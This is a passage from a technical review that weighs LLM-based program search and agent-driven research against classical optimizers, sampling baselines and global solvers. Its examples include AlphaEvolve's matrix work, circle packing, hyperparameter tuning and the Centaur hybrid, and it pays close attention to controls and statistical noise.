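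Now that the answer is known, someone could use published identities and rules for skipping operations to write a search space that contains it. The same is true of any discovery, so an optimizer's success is weak evidence if whoever wrote its search space already knew the answer. The proof shows that some research has no classical baseline. It doesn't show whether agents gain from the same freedom to change the search space on tasks with an automatic score, where a classical optimizer can compete.

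### How AlphaEvolve rewrote a search space

One such task is AlphaEvolve's search for ways to multiply small matrices using fewer multiplications. This amounts to splitting a three-dimensional array of numbers into as few simple pieces as possible, and an ordinary numerical optimizer can search for such a split. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) gave the system a standard gradient-based program for this search and let it edit the code. The edited programs improved the best known result for 14 matrix sizes. For 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, they found a method with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method needs.

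The published edits show that AlphaEvolve expanded the search space from two settings to 13 over 15 rounds. The original program varied only the learning rate and the scale of the starting numbers. AlphaEvolve added several kinds of random noise, a penalty for large values and a term that pulls the entries towards whole or half numbers, each with its own settings. It also shifted the ranges of the original two settings.

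The program still drew its settings uniformly from fixed ranges, so a simple classical method did the numerical search, while the language model defined the search space. TPE could not have added the half-number term by tuning the original two settings, but given all 13, it might well have done better than uniform draws.

Novikov and colleagues also ran ablations, removing parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time, on the matrix task and the kissing number problem (finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one). In the most relevant ablation, the system could edit only the loss function instead of the whole file, and it did worse. This is direct evidence that a larger search space helped. Performance also fell when the system always gave the model the original program instead of earlier successes, omitted background on the problem from its prompts, could not revise its own prompts, or used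 only a small language model. The results are averages over three runs.

However, every version in these tests still used a language model to write code, so the ablations show that AlphaEvolve benefits from its parts and from a larger space, but not that it beats a classical optimizer. Testing that would require tuning the original gradient program well and giving it the same total computing time. People can also widen the space themselves. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program, and Gideoni and colleagues discuss an uncertainty inequality for which people found a better formulation by hand.

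An ablation of a similar open-source system, *CodeEvolve* (2025), suggests that part of the benefit of evolution is speed. When packing 26 circles into a square, a naive version matched the full method but needed more than twice as many evaluations. With 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's published result.

In *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), AlphaEvolve edits a numerical optimizer that runs for about five hours on one graphics processor and outputs a bound on how fast very large matrices can be multiplied. Results improved when each new version started from the best solution its parent had found. But later versions then benefit from both better code and the many hours of numerical search that produced their starting point. Running the unedited optimizer for the same total time, restarting it from its own best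 solution, would separate the two effects.

### Cloud machines, chips and databases

Research on computer systems offers comparisons with strong human designs. *Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, to 11 problems, mostly using simulators to score the programs.

One problem was to finish a computing job by a deadline as cheaply as possible. Cloud companies sell spare machines, called spot instances, at discounts of 60 to 90 percent but can take them back at any time, and every interruption adds setup time. The best published policy keeps the job on a steady schedule and takes any available spot instance when the job falls behind. OpenEvolve started from a simpler greedy rule and ran for 400 rounds, which took five hours and cost less than $20. Its final policy tracks how stable the supply has been and, if there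 is time to spare, sometimes skips a spot instance that will probably disappear soon. On average it saved 7 percent more than the published policy.

Adjusting the constants in the published policy could not have produced the evolved policy's option to turn down an available machine. But the evolved policy also has many new thresholds and safety margins, which the search tuned on a sample of the test cases. Tuning the published policy's own safety buffer on the same sample would have shown how much of the 7 percent came from the new option.

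Another problem was spreading the parts of a large language model evenly over many chips. OpenEvolve started from DeepSeek's open-source code, which took 540 milliseconds to rearrange the parts. An unpublished program from a leading AI company took 19.6 milliseconds, and the evolved program took 3.7 with an equally good balance. Some of the gain came from replacing slow loops with array operations, which is ordinary engineering. The evolved program also used a zigzag arrangement that the company's engineers had found. Cheng and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that the language models had seen the company's code, so this looks like an independent discovery.

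The third problem was to order database transactions so that they interfere with each other as little as possible. Under the original rules, OpenEvolve only rediscovered the best published algorithm, which the model had probably seen in training. When the team dropped the limits on running time and reordering, OpenEvolve found schedules 34 percent shorter. That comparison favors OpenEvolve, because the published algorithm was designed to obey those limits. The evolved program also contains a classical hill climb that swaps random pairs and keeps any improvement. During the search, hill climbs that started from random schedules had stalled early, so the sorting and insertion steps that now run before the hill climb seem to matter.

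All three cases compare the evolved program with a human design, and none with a classical optimizer tuning that design. Different students also ran them with different settings. The team's follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is more systematic. It tests three program-search systems with two language models, using 100 rounds per run and three runs each. OpenEvolve did not beat the published policy for spot instances in these tests. On a scale where lower is better, the published policy scored 101.7, while OpenEvolve averaged 112.7 with GPT-5 and 107.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. Another system, GEPA, beat the policy with both models, averaging 99.1 and 95.7 respectively. The earlier search had four times as many rounds and combined GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the OpenEvolve result is not a failed replication, but it does show that not every program search would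 deliver the earlier 7 percent gain. The follow-up found no improvement over the human design on the cost of moving data between clouds.

### Ten thousand dashcam experiments

None of these cases shows how much of the gain came from structure and how much from better numerical settings. Li tried to measure this directly. Two agents, one based on Claude Opus and the other on Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked for 27 days on recognizing collisions in dashcam videos and completed 10,469 experiments. In each experiment, a pretrained network called the backbone turned video frames into features, and a smaller network, the encoder, learned to process the sequence of features. The score was average precision, which runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

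The search space had 6 backbones, 5 encoders and 4 ways of pooling the encoder's output, which makes 120 architectures. With 3 loss functions and 300 combinations of training options, there were 108,000 cells, each with further numerical settings. Li reports that the choice of backbone and encoder explains 94 percent of the variance in scores. After 50 trials the agents had reached 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search from scratch. Li concludes that the agents were searching for architectures and not just tuning settings.

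The 94 percent depends heavily on which options the agents tried and how often. It is the variance between groups of experiments divided by the total variance, with one group for each pair of backbone and encoder. Suppose a good backbone averages 0.9 and a bad one 0.5, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05. If half of the experiments use each backbone, the variance between groups is 0.04 and the variance within them is 0.0025, so the backbone explains 94 percent of the total. If only one experiment in ten uses the bad backbone, the share falls to 85 percent, and if none do, it falls to zero.

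Li's checks support this. With equal numbers of experiments in each group, the share drops to 50 percent. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, the winning backbone, the choice of encoder explains only 3.5 percent. Most of the effect therefore comes from features of a video-trained model working better for this task than features from most image models. That finding is useful, but an optimizer given the list of six backbones would have found it quickly. Twenty uniform draws from the list have a 97 percent chance of including V-JEPA 2, while the agents spent the first ten days on image models.

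The agents may have added V-JEPA 2 to the list themselves, which would be a real change to the search space. Their early trials also included a backbone that is not among the six, so the list may date from after the campaign began. But Li treats the space as a fixed list in the analysis, and in a fixed list the agents' only advantage over an optimizer is what they already know.

The comparison after 50 trials has a more serious flaw. Li counts only the 3,003 experiments after the last bug fix, so the agents had already run about 7,466 trials before their first counted one. By then they had a long leaderboard and had settled on the V-JEPA 2 backbone, while random search started with no information and drew that backbone in about one of every six trials. The scores are also hard to interpret, because Li gives 0.9245 as the best validation score of the whole campaign, which cannot be on the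 same scale as 0.985 after 50 trials.

TPE reached 0.987 after 50 trials, slightly above the agents, but it could only choose from experiments that the agents had already designed and run. Picking at random from the same pool did just as well. The comparison did not include Bayesian optimization from scratch, so neither result shows what TPE would have found in the full space.

Part of the agents' work was classical search. Each agent proposed three to five configurations per cycle, and an automatic sweep expanded them to about 25 by varying the settings. Li attributes 7.6 percent of the 10,469 completed experiments to the sweep. But the agents could have proposed at most 8,415 of them directly (1,683 cycles with up to five proposals each), so the sweep must account for at least 2,054, or nearly a fifth.

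People also did some of the most valuable work. For much of the campaign, the code silently ignored the agents' choices of loss function and pooling, and the agents did not notice. The best score rose from 0.848 to 0.9245 in jumps as people fixed four bugs. Li also develops Orze, the software that ran the campaign, and so has an interest in a good result.

On a second dataset, architecture explained 75 percent of the variance, with a different winning backbone. All 31 experiments there were random draws, so they confirm that architecture matters for this kind of task but do not test the agents.

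The paper gives little attention to its most relevant result. After the bug fixes, the agents proposed feeding features from three backbones into the encoder at once, which was not in the original design space. They tried more than 50 variants, and the best ranked tenth with a score of 0.9010. This is the only documented case where the agents clearly went outside the original design space, and the best variant they found was good but not as good as the best design already in that space.

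### What the accepted edits changed

The agent in *Autoresearch* has more freedom than Li's agents had, since it can rewrite the whole training script. How much that freedom contributed depends on the kinds of edits the agent kept. A settings change gives a new value to a number already in the script, while a structural edit adds, removes or replaces a part of the program.

An early session ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, according to a chart reproduced on the website Garry's List. In the first two, the agent halved the batch size, which allowed more training steps in five minutes, and lengthened the final phase, in which the learning rate falls. Both settings are among the 14 that Ferreira and colleagues gave to TPE, so a classical optimizer could have made the same changes.

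Another session lowered the score from 0.998 to 0.970, helped in particular by changes to weight decay and initialization. Weight decay is also one of the 14 settings. Initialization, which determines the random numbers a network starts from, is not on the list, but an engineer could easily add its scale. The agent's wider view of the code makes edits like this possible, but they do not require much invention. The tie between TPE and the Opus 4.6 code editor also suggests that structural edits added little on this script.

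*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample from program search, with 121 runs by four systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. A language model sorted the edits into nine overlapping types. Changes to settings were the most common, but structural edits were more likely to help. The odds of a higher score were 1.55 times as high for edits that changed the program's architecture, and 3.58 times as high for edits that brought in outside code, such as a library. The second figure is less reliable because outside code was the only category where the model's labels did not agree well with a human's.

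Pelleriti and colleagues then tested how much of the progress on the mathematical tasks was just tuning. They write a program as p = s(θ), where s is its structure and θ its adjustable numbers. Freezing the structure s₀ of a program from the middle of a run and tuning only θ gives a best score f\*(s₀), and the difference

Δ = (final best score of the run) − f\*(s₀)

is what the rest of the run added beyond tuning. To estimate it, a language model picked out the adjustable numbers, typically six, and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimization then had 24 evaluations.

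Tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. For 15 of them, the team also compared the tuned score with the original run's final best score, and tuning matched or exceeded it in 13. In one geometry problem, the original run reached 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning a program from the middle of that run reached 0.886.

In those 13 cases, ordinary tuning could have matched any gain from changing the structure in the later rounds. The language model was still needed to write the programs and choose the ranges, but the result means that an agent fully free to change the search space may spend much of its budget on numerical tuning, which a classical optimizer does better. Pelleriti and colleagues recommend publishing the tuned score of a mid-run program next to the final score, so readers can see how much of the gain came from new structure.

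## The case that simple sampling or a numerical solver does as well as program search

In tests by Pelleriti and colleagues, tuning the numbers in a half-finished program often achieved as much as the rest of the run. This suggests that the search procedure may contribute little, and several groups have tested that directly. They think good results come from a capable language model and a well-posed problem, and that a much simpler procedure would have found them too. Some of these groups keep the language model but simplify the search around it, while others replace both with a numerical solver.

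### Nine problems at twenty dollars each

Gideoni and colleagues took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and gave each method $20 per problem for model calls. They used ShinkaEvolve for program search because AlphaEvolve is not public. Their first baseline is independent sampling with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second, their variant called conditioned sampling, samples in batches of 20. After the first batch, each prompt includes three randomly chosen working programs from the previous batch and their scores. After ten batches, the search starts again from nothing.

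| Problem | Better | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
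| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and conditioned sampling did so on six. On two problems, all three methods found the same answer. On the other seven, independent sampling won two and lost five, while conditioned sampling won four and lost three. The claim that a simple baseline is competitive therefore holds for conditioned sampling but somewhat overstates how well independent sampling did.

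ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time, so its results are partly luck. For example, its circle packing scored 2.63598, but in a separate test with equally sparse instructions it reached that value in only one of three runs. A second set of runs could easily have moved the count by a problem or two in either direction. Gideoni and colleagues did help ShinkaEvolve by adjusting some of its settings, since it was not competitive with the defaults.

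Conditioned sampling does less well against AlphaEvolve. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four problems, but on the kissing number problem it found 438 spheres, while AlphaEvolve found 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap isn't evidence that its search procedure is better, but it does show that $20 of simple sampling sometimes falls far short.

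The pattern was similar in two other fields. On ten programming-contest problems, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, Gideoni and colleagues compared the baselines with AIDE, a system built for such competitions, giving each method 24 hours and one graphics processor. Conditioned sampling matched or beat AIDE on six, and independent sampling on only two. This test is the closest to machine-learning research, and it required less simple baselines. First drafts almost never ran, so the researchers added a step in which the model debugs its program until it works.

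### What the prompt, the formulation and luck contribute

If the search procedure matters so little, something else must explain why published systems differ, and it may be the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the model the best known score, suggests where to put the larger circles and names numerical optimizers that it could call. ShinkaEvolve found its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only stated the problem. Six runs are too few to rule out chance. If the hints made no difference, the two failures would still both fall in the group without hints one time in five.

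The same hints made the baselines worse. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626, and conditioned sampling from 2.63590 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the developers of ShinkaEvolve wrote the hints to correct mistakes their own system tends to make. Giving every method the same prompt may therefore be unfair if the prompt was written with one of them in mind.

The formulation of the problem had a much clearer effect. The uncertainty inequality concerns how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve and all the methods in the table built the function from the first four terms of a series, so they had only a few numbers to choose. They lowered the earlier bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight terms and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, both baselines and ShinkaEvolve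 reached 0.3482, so the new formulation lowered the bound about 20 times as much as the search had.

This agrees with the argument that large gains come from changing the search space, but here people made the change. No search procedure could have made it, because the scorer accepted only coefficients of the original series. The experiment didn't test whether a language model would have proposed the change if allowed to rewrite the scorer's input format.

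Luck matters most when scores are noisy. In one experiment, the methods designed agent scaffolds, which were fixed sequences of language-model calls for answering questions from a mathematics competition. The methods chose among about 50 candidates using 30 questions from 2024, each asked three times. Every chosen scaffold's accuracy dropped by more than 10 points on the 2025 questions. A hand-written scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer dropped by only about 5 points, and it scored higher on the 2025 questions than all the chosen scaffolds.

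By a rough calculation, noise and harder questions account for the whole drop, even if the candidates are all equally good. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that it takes about 60 repetitions per question to reduce the standard deviation of a score to half a point. The standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three repetitions it is about 0.5 × √(60/3) ≈ 2.2 points. The highest score among 50 equally good candidates is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the true value, or about 5 points. The harder questions account for the other 5 points.

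When the team scored the chosen scaffolds ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold beat the one from independent sampling 49 percent of the time. Their remedy is to test every candidate on a few repetitions and then retest the top fifth on more. With that change, independent sampling picked a scaffold about as good as a majority vote over ten answers. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) similarly retimed the winners of separate searches on fresh problems before choosing one, because programs running side by side had slowed each other down and distorted the timings.

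### Always editing the best program

Independent sampling discards every program except the final winner. The smallest fix is to keep one program and edit it. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) does this with a method called hill sampling, which prompts the model for a batch of edits to the best program so far, scores them all, and replaces the program if the best edit scores at least as well. It has no archive and no rule for keeping the candidates varied.

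The team tested hill sampling on three mathematical problems, using a different open-weight model for each, and gave every method the same number of model answers. With batches of 512 edits, hill sampling packed 26 circles with a total radius of 2.635983 in under five hours on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Repeated sampling, in which the model always edits the original program, did not reach that total. On the Erdős problem, hill sampling improved on AlphaEvolve's bound in 12 hours, and its best run beat the best run of repeated sampling.

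Beck and colleagues describe their circle packing as a new record among published methods, but it exceeds the previous one by less than 0.00000001. The two are equal within the tolerance that Gideoni and colleagues use. The more useful finding comes from the Erdős problem, where Beck's team tried adding larger archives, deliberately varied examples and separate subpopulations, and showing the model what its program printed. None of these additions gave a significant advantage, and most lowered the score.

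On the third problem, sums and differences of sets, every method got stuck at 1.1095, where ShinkaEvolve had also stopped in the $20 test. A bad formulation held back the simple and complicated methods alike. The starting program searched for whole numbers below 250, but the best known sets are sparse and contain numbers in the millions. A later run with a different model, no starting program and a hint about sparseness reached 99 percent of AlphaEvolve's score, up from 96 percent.

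Beck and colleagues ran each method three times. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) studied the same question with far more data, over 3.1 million model answers, in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. Harness is their word for the scaffold. Their baseline is in effect hill sampling, since the model always edits the best program so far. They added the parts of two well-known systems to this baseline one at a time, which produced 30 harnesses. They tested these with four models on three problems, running each harness five times per combination of model and problem and the baseline 30 or 100 times.

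No harness was reliably better than the baseline across the 12 combinations. The most promising one edits the best program 80 percent of the time and a random earlier one otherwise. If it had been the only harness tested, its advantage would count as significant, with a 2 percent probability of arising by chance. But the best of 30 harnesses will often look good by luck, and correcting for this raises the probability to 68 percent. The complete OpenEvolve recipe came last. With five runs per harness, the study could have missed moderate advantages, but it makes a large general advantage unlikely.

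The same data support the claim that much of the performance comes from the model. With the baseline search, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged 24.5 percent of the reference score on the Heilbronn problem, and a 20-billion-parameter model averaged 91.3 percent with a fifth as many attempts. No change of harness had nearly as large an effect. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) compared 15 models inside an evolutionary search and found that stronger models increasingly concentrated on the area around good solutions, while weaker ones kept drifting between distant ideas. This difference in behaviour may help explain the performance gap.

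Gupta and colleagues nevertheless found a way to improve on the baseline. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and kept the best five after a quarter of the run, then two, then one. This method is close to successive halving and uses the same budget as five full runs. Its average score was 85.75 percent, compared with 84.35 for five runs of the baseline and 84.54 for five different harnesses run to the end. However, almost two-thirds of the gain over the baseline came from the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem. For the other 11 combinations of model and problem, the average gain was about half a point.

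Other results favour a more elaborate search. *EvoX* (2026), a system that also revises its own search strategy, had the best or joint best result on seven of eight mathematical problems with GPT-5, ahead of OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Beating those two is weak evidence, given how they fared against simpler methods. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) is a better test. It searched for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services, and gave each method ten runs of 64 proposals. Evolution kept improving throughout, whereas prompting the model without feedback gained little after the first few draws.

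That result is evidence against independent sampling but not against hill sampling, which also uses feedback. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?*, found a similar difference on programming-contest problems. At equal token budgets, refining one program at a time beat both independent sampling and their versions of ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve. The strongest simple method therefore builds on earlier results, and an evaluator who compares a scaffold only with independent sampling is using a weak baseline.

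### Solvers in place of the language model

These baselines all test the scaffold, but a language model still writes the programs, so even a tie would not show that the task can be done without a model. Testing that requires a method that uses no model, and the evolved programs suggest one.

Many evolved programs contain a conventional numerical optimizer. The programs that AlphaEvolve wrote for *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) often check a few special cases and then run an optimization procedure. *EvoX* reports one solution refined with SLSQP, a standard routine that starts from a rough solution and adjusts all its numbers until no small change improves the score without breaking a constraint. For an autocorrelation inequality, the evolved program used gradient-based optimization instead. OpenEvolve also arrived at SLSQP when it was run on the problem of packing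 26 circles.

Such a routine finds the best layout near its starting point, so its result depends on where it starts. The natural control is to run it from thousands of random starting points and keep the best result. The $20 test did not include this control, and its budget excluded the programs' computing time. Each program could run for five minutes, so 2,000 programs could run up to 167 hours of numerical search in total.

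Several groups have gone further and used global solvers. A global solver divides the possible solutions into regions and calculates for each region a score that nothing inside it can beat. It discards the region if that limit is worse than the best solution found so far. To do this it needs the formulas of the problem and not just measured scores, so it is not a black-box method. It could not tune Karpathy's training script, for example. Packing circles, on the other hand, takes a few lines of algebra. For circles with centres (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radii rᵢ in a unit square, the solver has to maximize the sum of the radii subject to

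rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, rᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every pair.

In *Global Optimization for Combinatorial Geometry Problems Revisited in the Era of LLMs*, Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) formulated three of AlphaEvolve's geometry problems this way and gave them to two unmodified solvers, the commercial Xpress and the open-source SCIP. The table lists the cases in which the solvers beat a record that AlphaEvolve held.

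| Problem | Better | AlphaEvolve | Solver | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 points in the plane, squared distance ratio | lower | 12.88927 | 12.88924 | 0.0002% |
| 14 points in space, squared distance ratio | lower | 4.16585 | 4.16578 | 0.002% |
| 32 circles in a square, sum of radii | higher | 2.93794 | 2.93957 | 0.06% |
| 11 hexagons in a hexagon, side length | lower | 3.93010 | 3.92485 | 0.13% |
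| 12 hexagons in a hexagon, side length | lower | 3.94192 | 3.94165 | 0.007% |

The hexagon results often took only minutes with default settings. In the 16-point problem, the solver, ShinkaEvolve and both sampling baselines found the same value to within rounding, so they probably all reached the same arrangement. Two team members work for the company that sells Xpress, but anyone can check a packing, and SCIP also found the 32-circle packing.

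*Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems* (Berthold, Kamp and colleagues, 2026), a longer follow-up, gives more detail on time. A typical search spent up to 83 minutes on local optimization from random starting points, then up to 2 hours and 47 minutes on the global solve. The team often got better results with the random starts than without them, so the simple restart control contributed to the success. The global solve came within 1 percent of the best known score in about 3 seconds for circles in a square and in 18 minutes for polygons. But the improvements over AlphaEvolve were all below 0.2 percent, so the time needed to get within 1 percent is a poor guide to how long it takes to set a record.

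The solvers' results depend on how the problem is formulated, as the language models' results did. In the polygon problems, the team added a condition that the centres must stay a certain distance apart. The condition is redundant, because the shapes cannot overlap anyway, but the solver found a packing in 734 of 750 cases with it and 416 without it. Another change, meant to rule out mirror images and renumbered copies of the same packing, made the results worse in 539 cases. People with years of experience in optimization designed these formulations after AlphaEvolve had drawn attention to the problems. The comparison shows that the records did not require a language model, but it does not measure how much human work took the model's place.

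The solvers also don't usually prove that their packings are the best possible. For six or more polygons, the calculated limit generally stayed at the value given by comparing areas, and the gap between limit and packing was typically about 13 percent. Proof is more feasible for the Heilbronn problem. In *From Global Optimization to Exact Coordinates*, Sudermann-Merx (2026) used a general-purpose solver to find a provably optimal placement of nine points in a square, up to numerical tolerances, in about eight minutes on a laptop. Ten points took just under seven hours. Sampling and program search can produce good arrangements but cannot prove them optimal.

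For larger numbers of points, the records come from heuristic search. *A record-winning optimization algorithm for the Heilbronn triangle problem with AI assistance* (Sudermann-Merx and Stead, 2026) describes a program that held 218 of the 294 records in the public tables on November 28, 2026. The program moves single points by linear programming, removes and reinserts the points that form the smallest triangles, and screens tens of thousands of starting arrangements a minute on a graphics processor. No language model takes part in the search, so the result would usually count as a win for classical optimization. But Claude wrote nearly all of the program, ran the experiments and contributed many of the ideas, while people supplied the first search engines, some of the main ideas and the rules for checking results. A solver's win therefore shows that the search can run without a language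 model, but not that the solver could have been built as quickly without one.

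## The case for combining language models with classical optimizers

Language models and classical optimizers seem to fail at different things. In the component tests by Rychert and colleagues, a language model picked good starting points but forecast scores poorly. TPE and CMA-ES estimate carefully from data, but start with no information about what a learning rate is. A system that uses both might therefore beat either one alone. Ferreira and colleagues draw this conclusion from their *autoresearch* runs, where their own hybrid had the best average score.

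### Forecasting and taking turns

*Large Language Models to Enhance Bayesian Optimization* (Liu, Astorga and colleagues, 2024) introduces LLAMBO, which keeps the loop of Bayesian optimization but replaces the statistical model with a language model. LLAMBO writes each past trial as a line of text with its settings and score, then prompts the model to predict the score of a new candidate. Because a single prediction gives no measure of uncertainty, LLAMBO repeats the prompt several times, shuffling the order of the past trials each time. It uses the mean of the predictions as μ and their standard deviation as σ, then picks the next trial by expected improvement as usual.

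The candidates come from the model too. LLAMBO names a target score and asks for settings likely to produce it. For a score to be minimized, the target is

s′ = s_min − α(s_max − s_min),

where s_min and s_max are the best and worst scores so far. If these are 0.980 and 0.990, α = −0.2 gives a target of 0.982, which is within the range already seen, while α = 0.01 gives 0.9799, slightly better than anything yet. Raising α above zero made the candidates worse on average, although the best single candidates came from α = 0.01.

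Liu and colleagues tested LLAMBO with GPT-3.5 on 50 tuning tasks, half of them with private or synthetic data that the model could not have memorized. With 25 trials per search, LLAMBO did better on average than four classical optimizers, including TPE and SMAC, and its lead was largest early in the search. In the much longer *autoresearch* runs, it did no better than random search.

*Sequential Large Language Model-Based Hyper-parameter Optimization* (Mahammadli and Ertekin, 2024) describes a simpler arrangement, SLLMBO, in which a fair coin decides before each trial whether the language model or TPE chooses the settings. Both work from the results so far. TPE is included to widen the search, because the language model tended to refine one small region when it worked alone. On one energy-use task, the scores from the model alone had a standard deviation of 2.0, compared with 4.9 and 6.4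 for two packages that use TPE.

The hybrid beat classical Bayesian optimization on 9 of 14 tasks. This is weak evidence, because every experiment used the same random seed, and a fair coin lands heads at least 9 times in 14 tosses about one time in five.

### Centaur step by step

Centaur, the hybrid in the *autoresearch* comparison, also shows the language model what the optimizer has worked out so far. Ferreira and colleagues chose CMA-ES because its internal state fits into a prompt. The mean m is an ordinary configuration, the step size σ is one number, and the covariance matrix C is a table labelled with the names of the settings. TPE's densities would be much harder to put into words. Each trial goes as follows:

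1. CMA-ES draws a proposal from its current distribution.
2. With probability 0.3, the language model gets a turn. It sees the proposal, m, σ, C, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and it may return a different configuration.
3. The script trains the network with the chosen configuration.
4. CMA-ES updates m, σ and C from the score, even if the configuration came from the language model.

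The model can accept the proposal but rarely does. Qwen 27B overrode CMA-ES on every turn, and Qwen 0.8B did so on 95 percent of its turns. In practice, Centaur therefore switches between the optimizer and the model much as SLLMBO does, but with unequal odds and a better-informed prompt. Because of the last step, a successful override also moves the centre of the distribution towards it and so influences later proposals.

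In trial 136 of one run, the language model overrode a proposal from CMA-ES. CMA-ES had proposed full-range attention in every layer, a device batch size of 61, a total batch size of 133,143 and a learning rate of 0.208 for one group of parameters. The language model switched every layer to short-range attention, which needs less memory, and raised the learning rate to 0.3. It changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, both powers of two, which suit the way the chip stores and multiplies numbers. The trial scored 0.9837, the best so far in that run.

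These are changes an experienced engineer might make, and CMA-ES has no information about chips or attention. But the proposal that the override replaced never ran, so nobody knows whether it would have scored worse. Over the whole run, 6 of the model's 88 trials (about 7 percent) set a new best score, compared with 18 of the other 187 (about 10 percent). Ferreira and colleagues see the six as evidence that the model adds something. It may, despite its lower rate, because its trials also influence CMA-ES.

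### How large the gain is

| Method | Best bits-per-byte (mean ± deviation) | Lead over TPE, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 2.2 |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 0.4 |
| Centaur, Qwen 0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 0.2 |
| Centaur, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 | 0.1 |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | – |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | −0.7 |

Centaur performs about as well as TPE with three of the four models. Its lead with Qwen 27B is 0.0005, which is smaller than the 0.0013 shift in TPE's average when the team later added more runs. With Opus 4.6 the lead is 0.0029, or 2.2 standard errors, but with only three runs of each method, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. Opus was also the best of the four models tried, which makes a lead by chance more likely.

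Two other comparisons favour Centaur more clearly. With all four models, its runs varied much less than those of CMA-ES, so the hybrid seems to protect the search from bad luck. Within Centaur, Opus beat Qwen 27B by about three standard errors. Both used the same optimizer, so the difference probably reflects the quality of the models' suggestions.

Ferreira and colleagues also varied the model's share of the trials, with two runs per share and three at the default of 30 percent.

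| Model's share of trials | Centaur, Qwen 0.8B | Centaur, Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9744 | 0.9758 |
| 20% | 0.9748 | 0.9748 |
| 30% | 0.9766 | 0.9763 |
| 50% | 0.9768 | 0.9746 |
| 80% | 0.9849 | 0.9902 |

When the language model's share of the search rises to 80 percent, the result with Qwen 27B worsens to 0.9902, almost exactly what the same model reached with no optimizer. Two runs are too few to say which share below 80 percent is best, but they suggest that CMA-ES has to keep a large part of the search for the hybrid to work, at least with models of this size.

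### The control that is missing

Comparing Centaur with plain CMA-ES tests two additions at once: knowledge about transformers and chips, and a language model that monitors the run. An engineer could build much of that knowledge into CMA-ES without a language model, by rounding batch sizes to powers of two, preferring short-range attention and favouring learning rates in the usual range. Ferreira and colleagues did not test CMA-ES with these rules, but if it also reached 0.9739, the language model's monitoring would have added nothing to the score.

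Tools for combining language models with classical optimizers exist. *HapBO* (2026) reviews a family of optimizers that accept a prior belief about where the best settings lie, several of which rely on it less as results contradict it. In HapBO, a language model reads a task description and writes down such a belief and a level of trust in it, and a compiler turns both into a form that Bayesian optimization can use. In a related test on tabular data, *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) found that classical search given a good default configuration soon matched a language-model adviser.

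A second control would fill the model's turns with random variations on the best configuration so far. Qwen 0.8B makes this one worth running. Alone, it got nowhere with the 14 settings, yet with a tenth of the trials in Centaur it averaged 0.9744, about as good as Opus at 30 percent. Perhaps even a tiny model has a few useful habits, such as choosing round numbers. Or perhaps CMA-ES just benefits from an occasional jolt, whatever its source. (Two lucky runs would explain it as well.)

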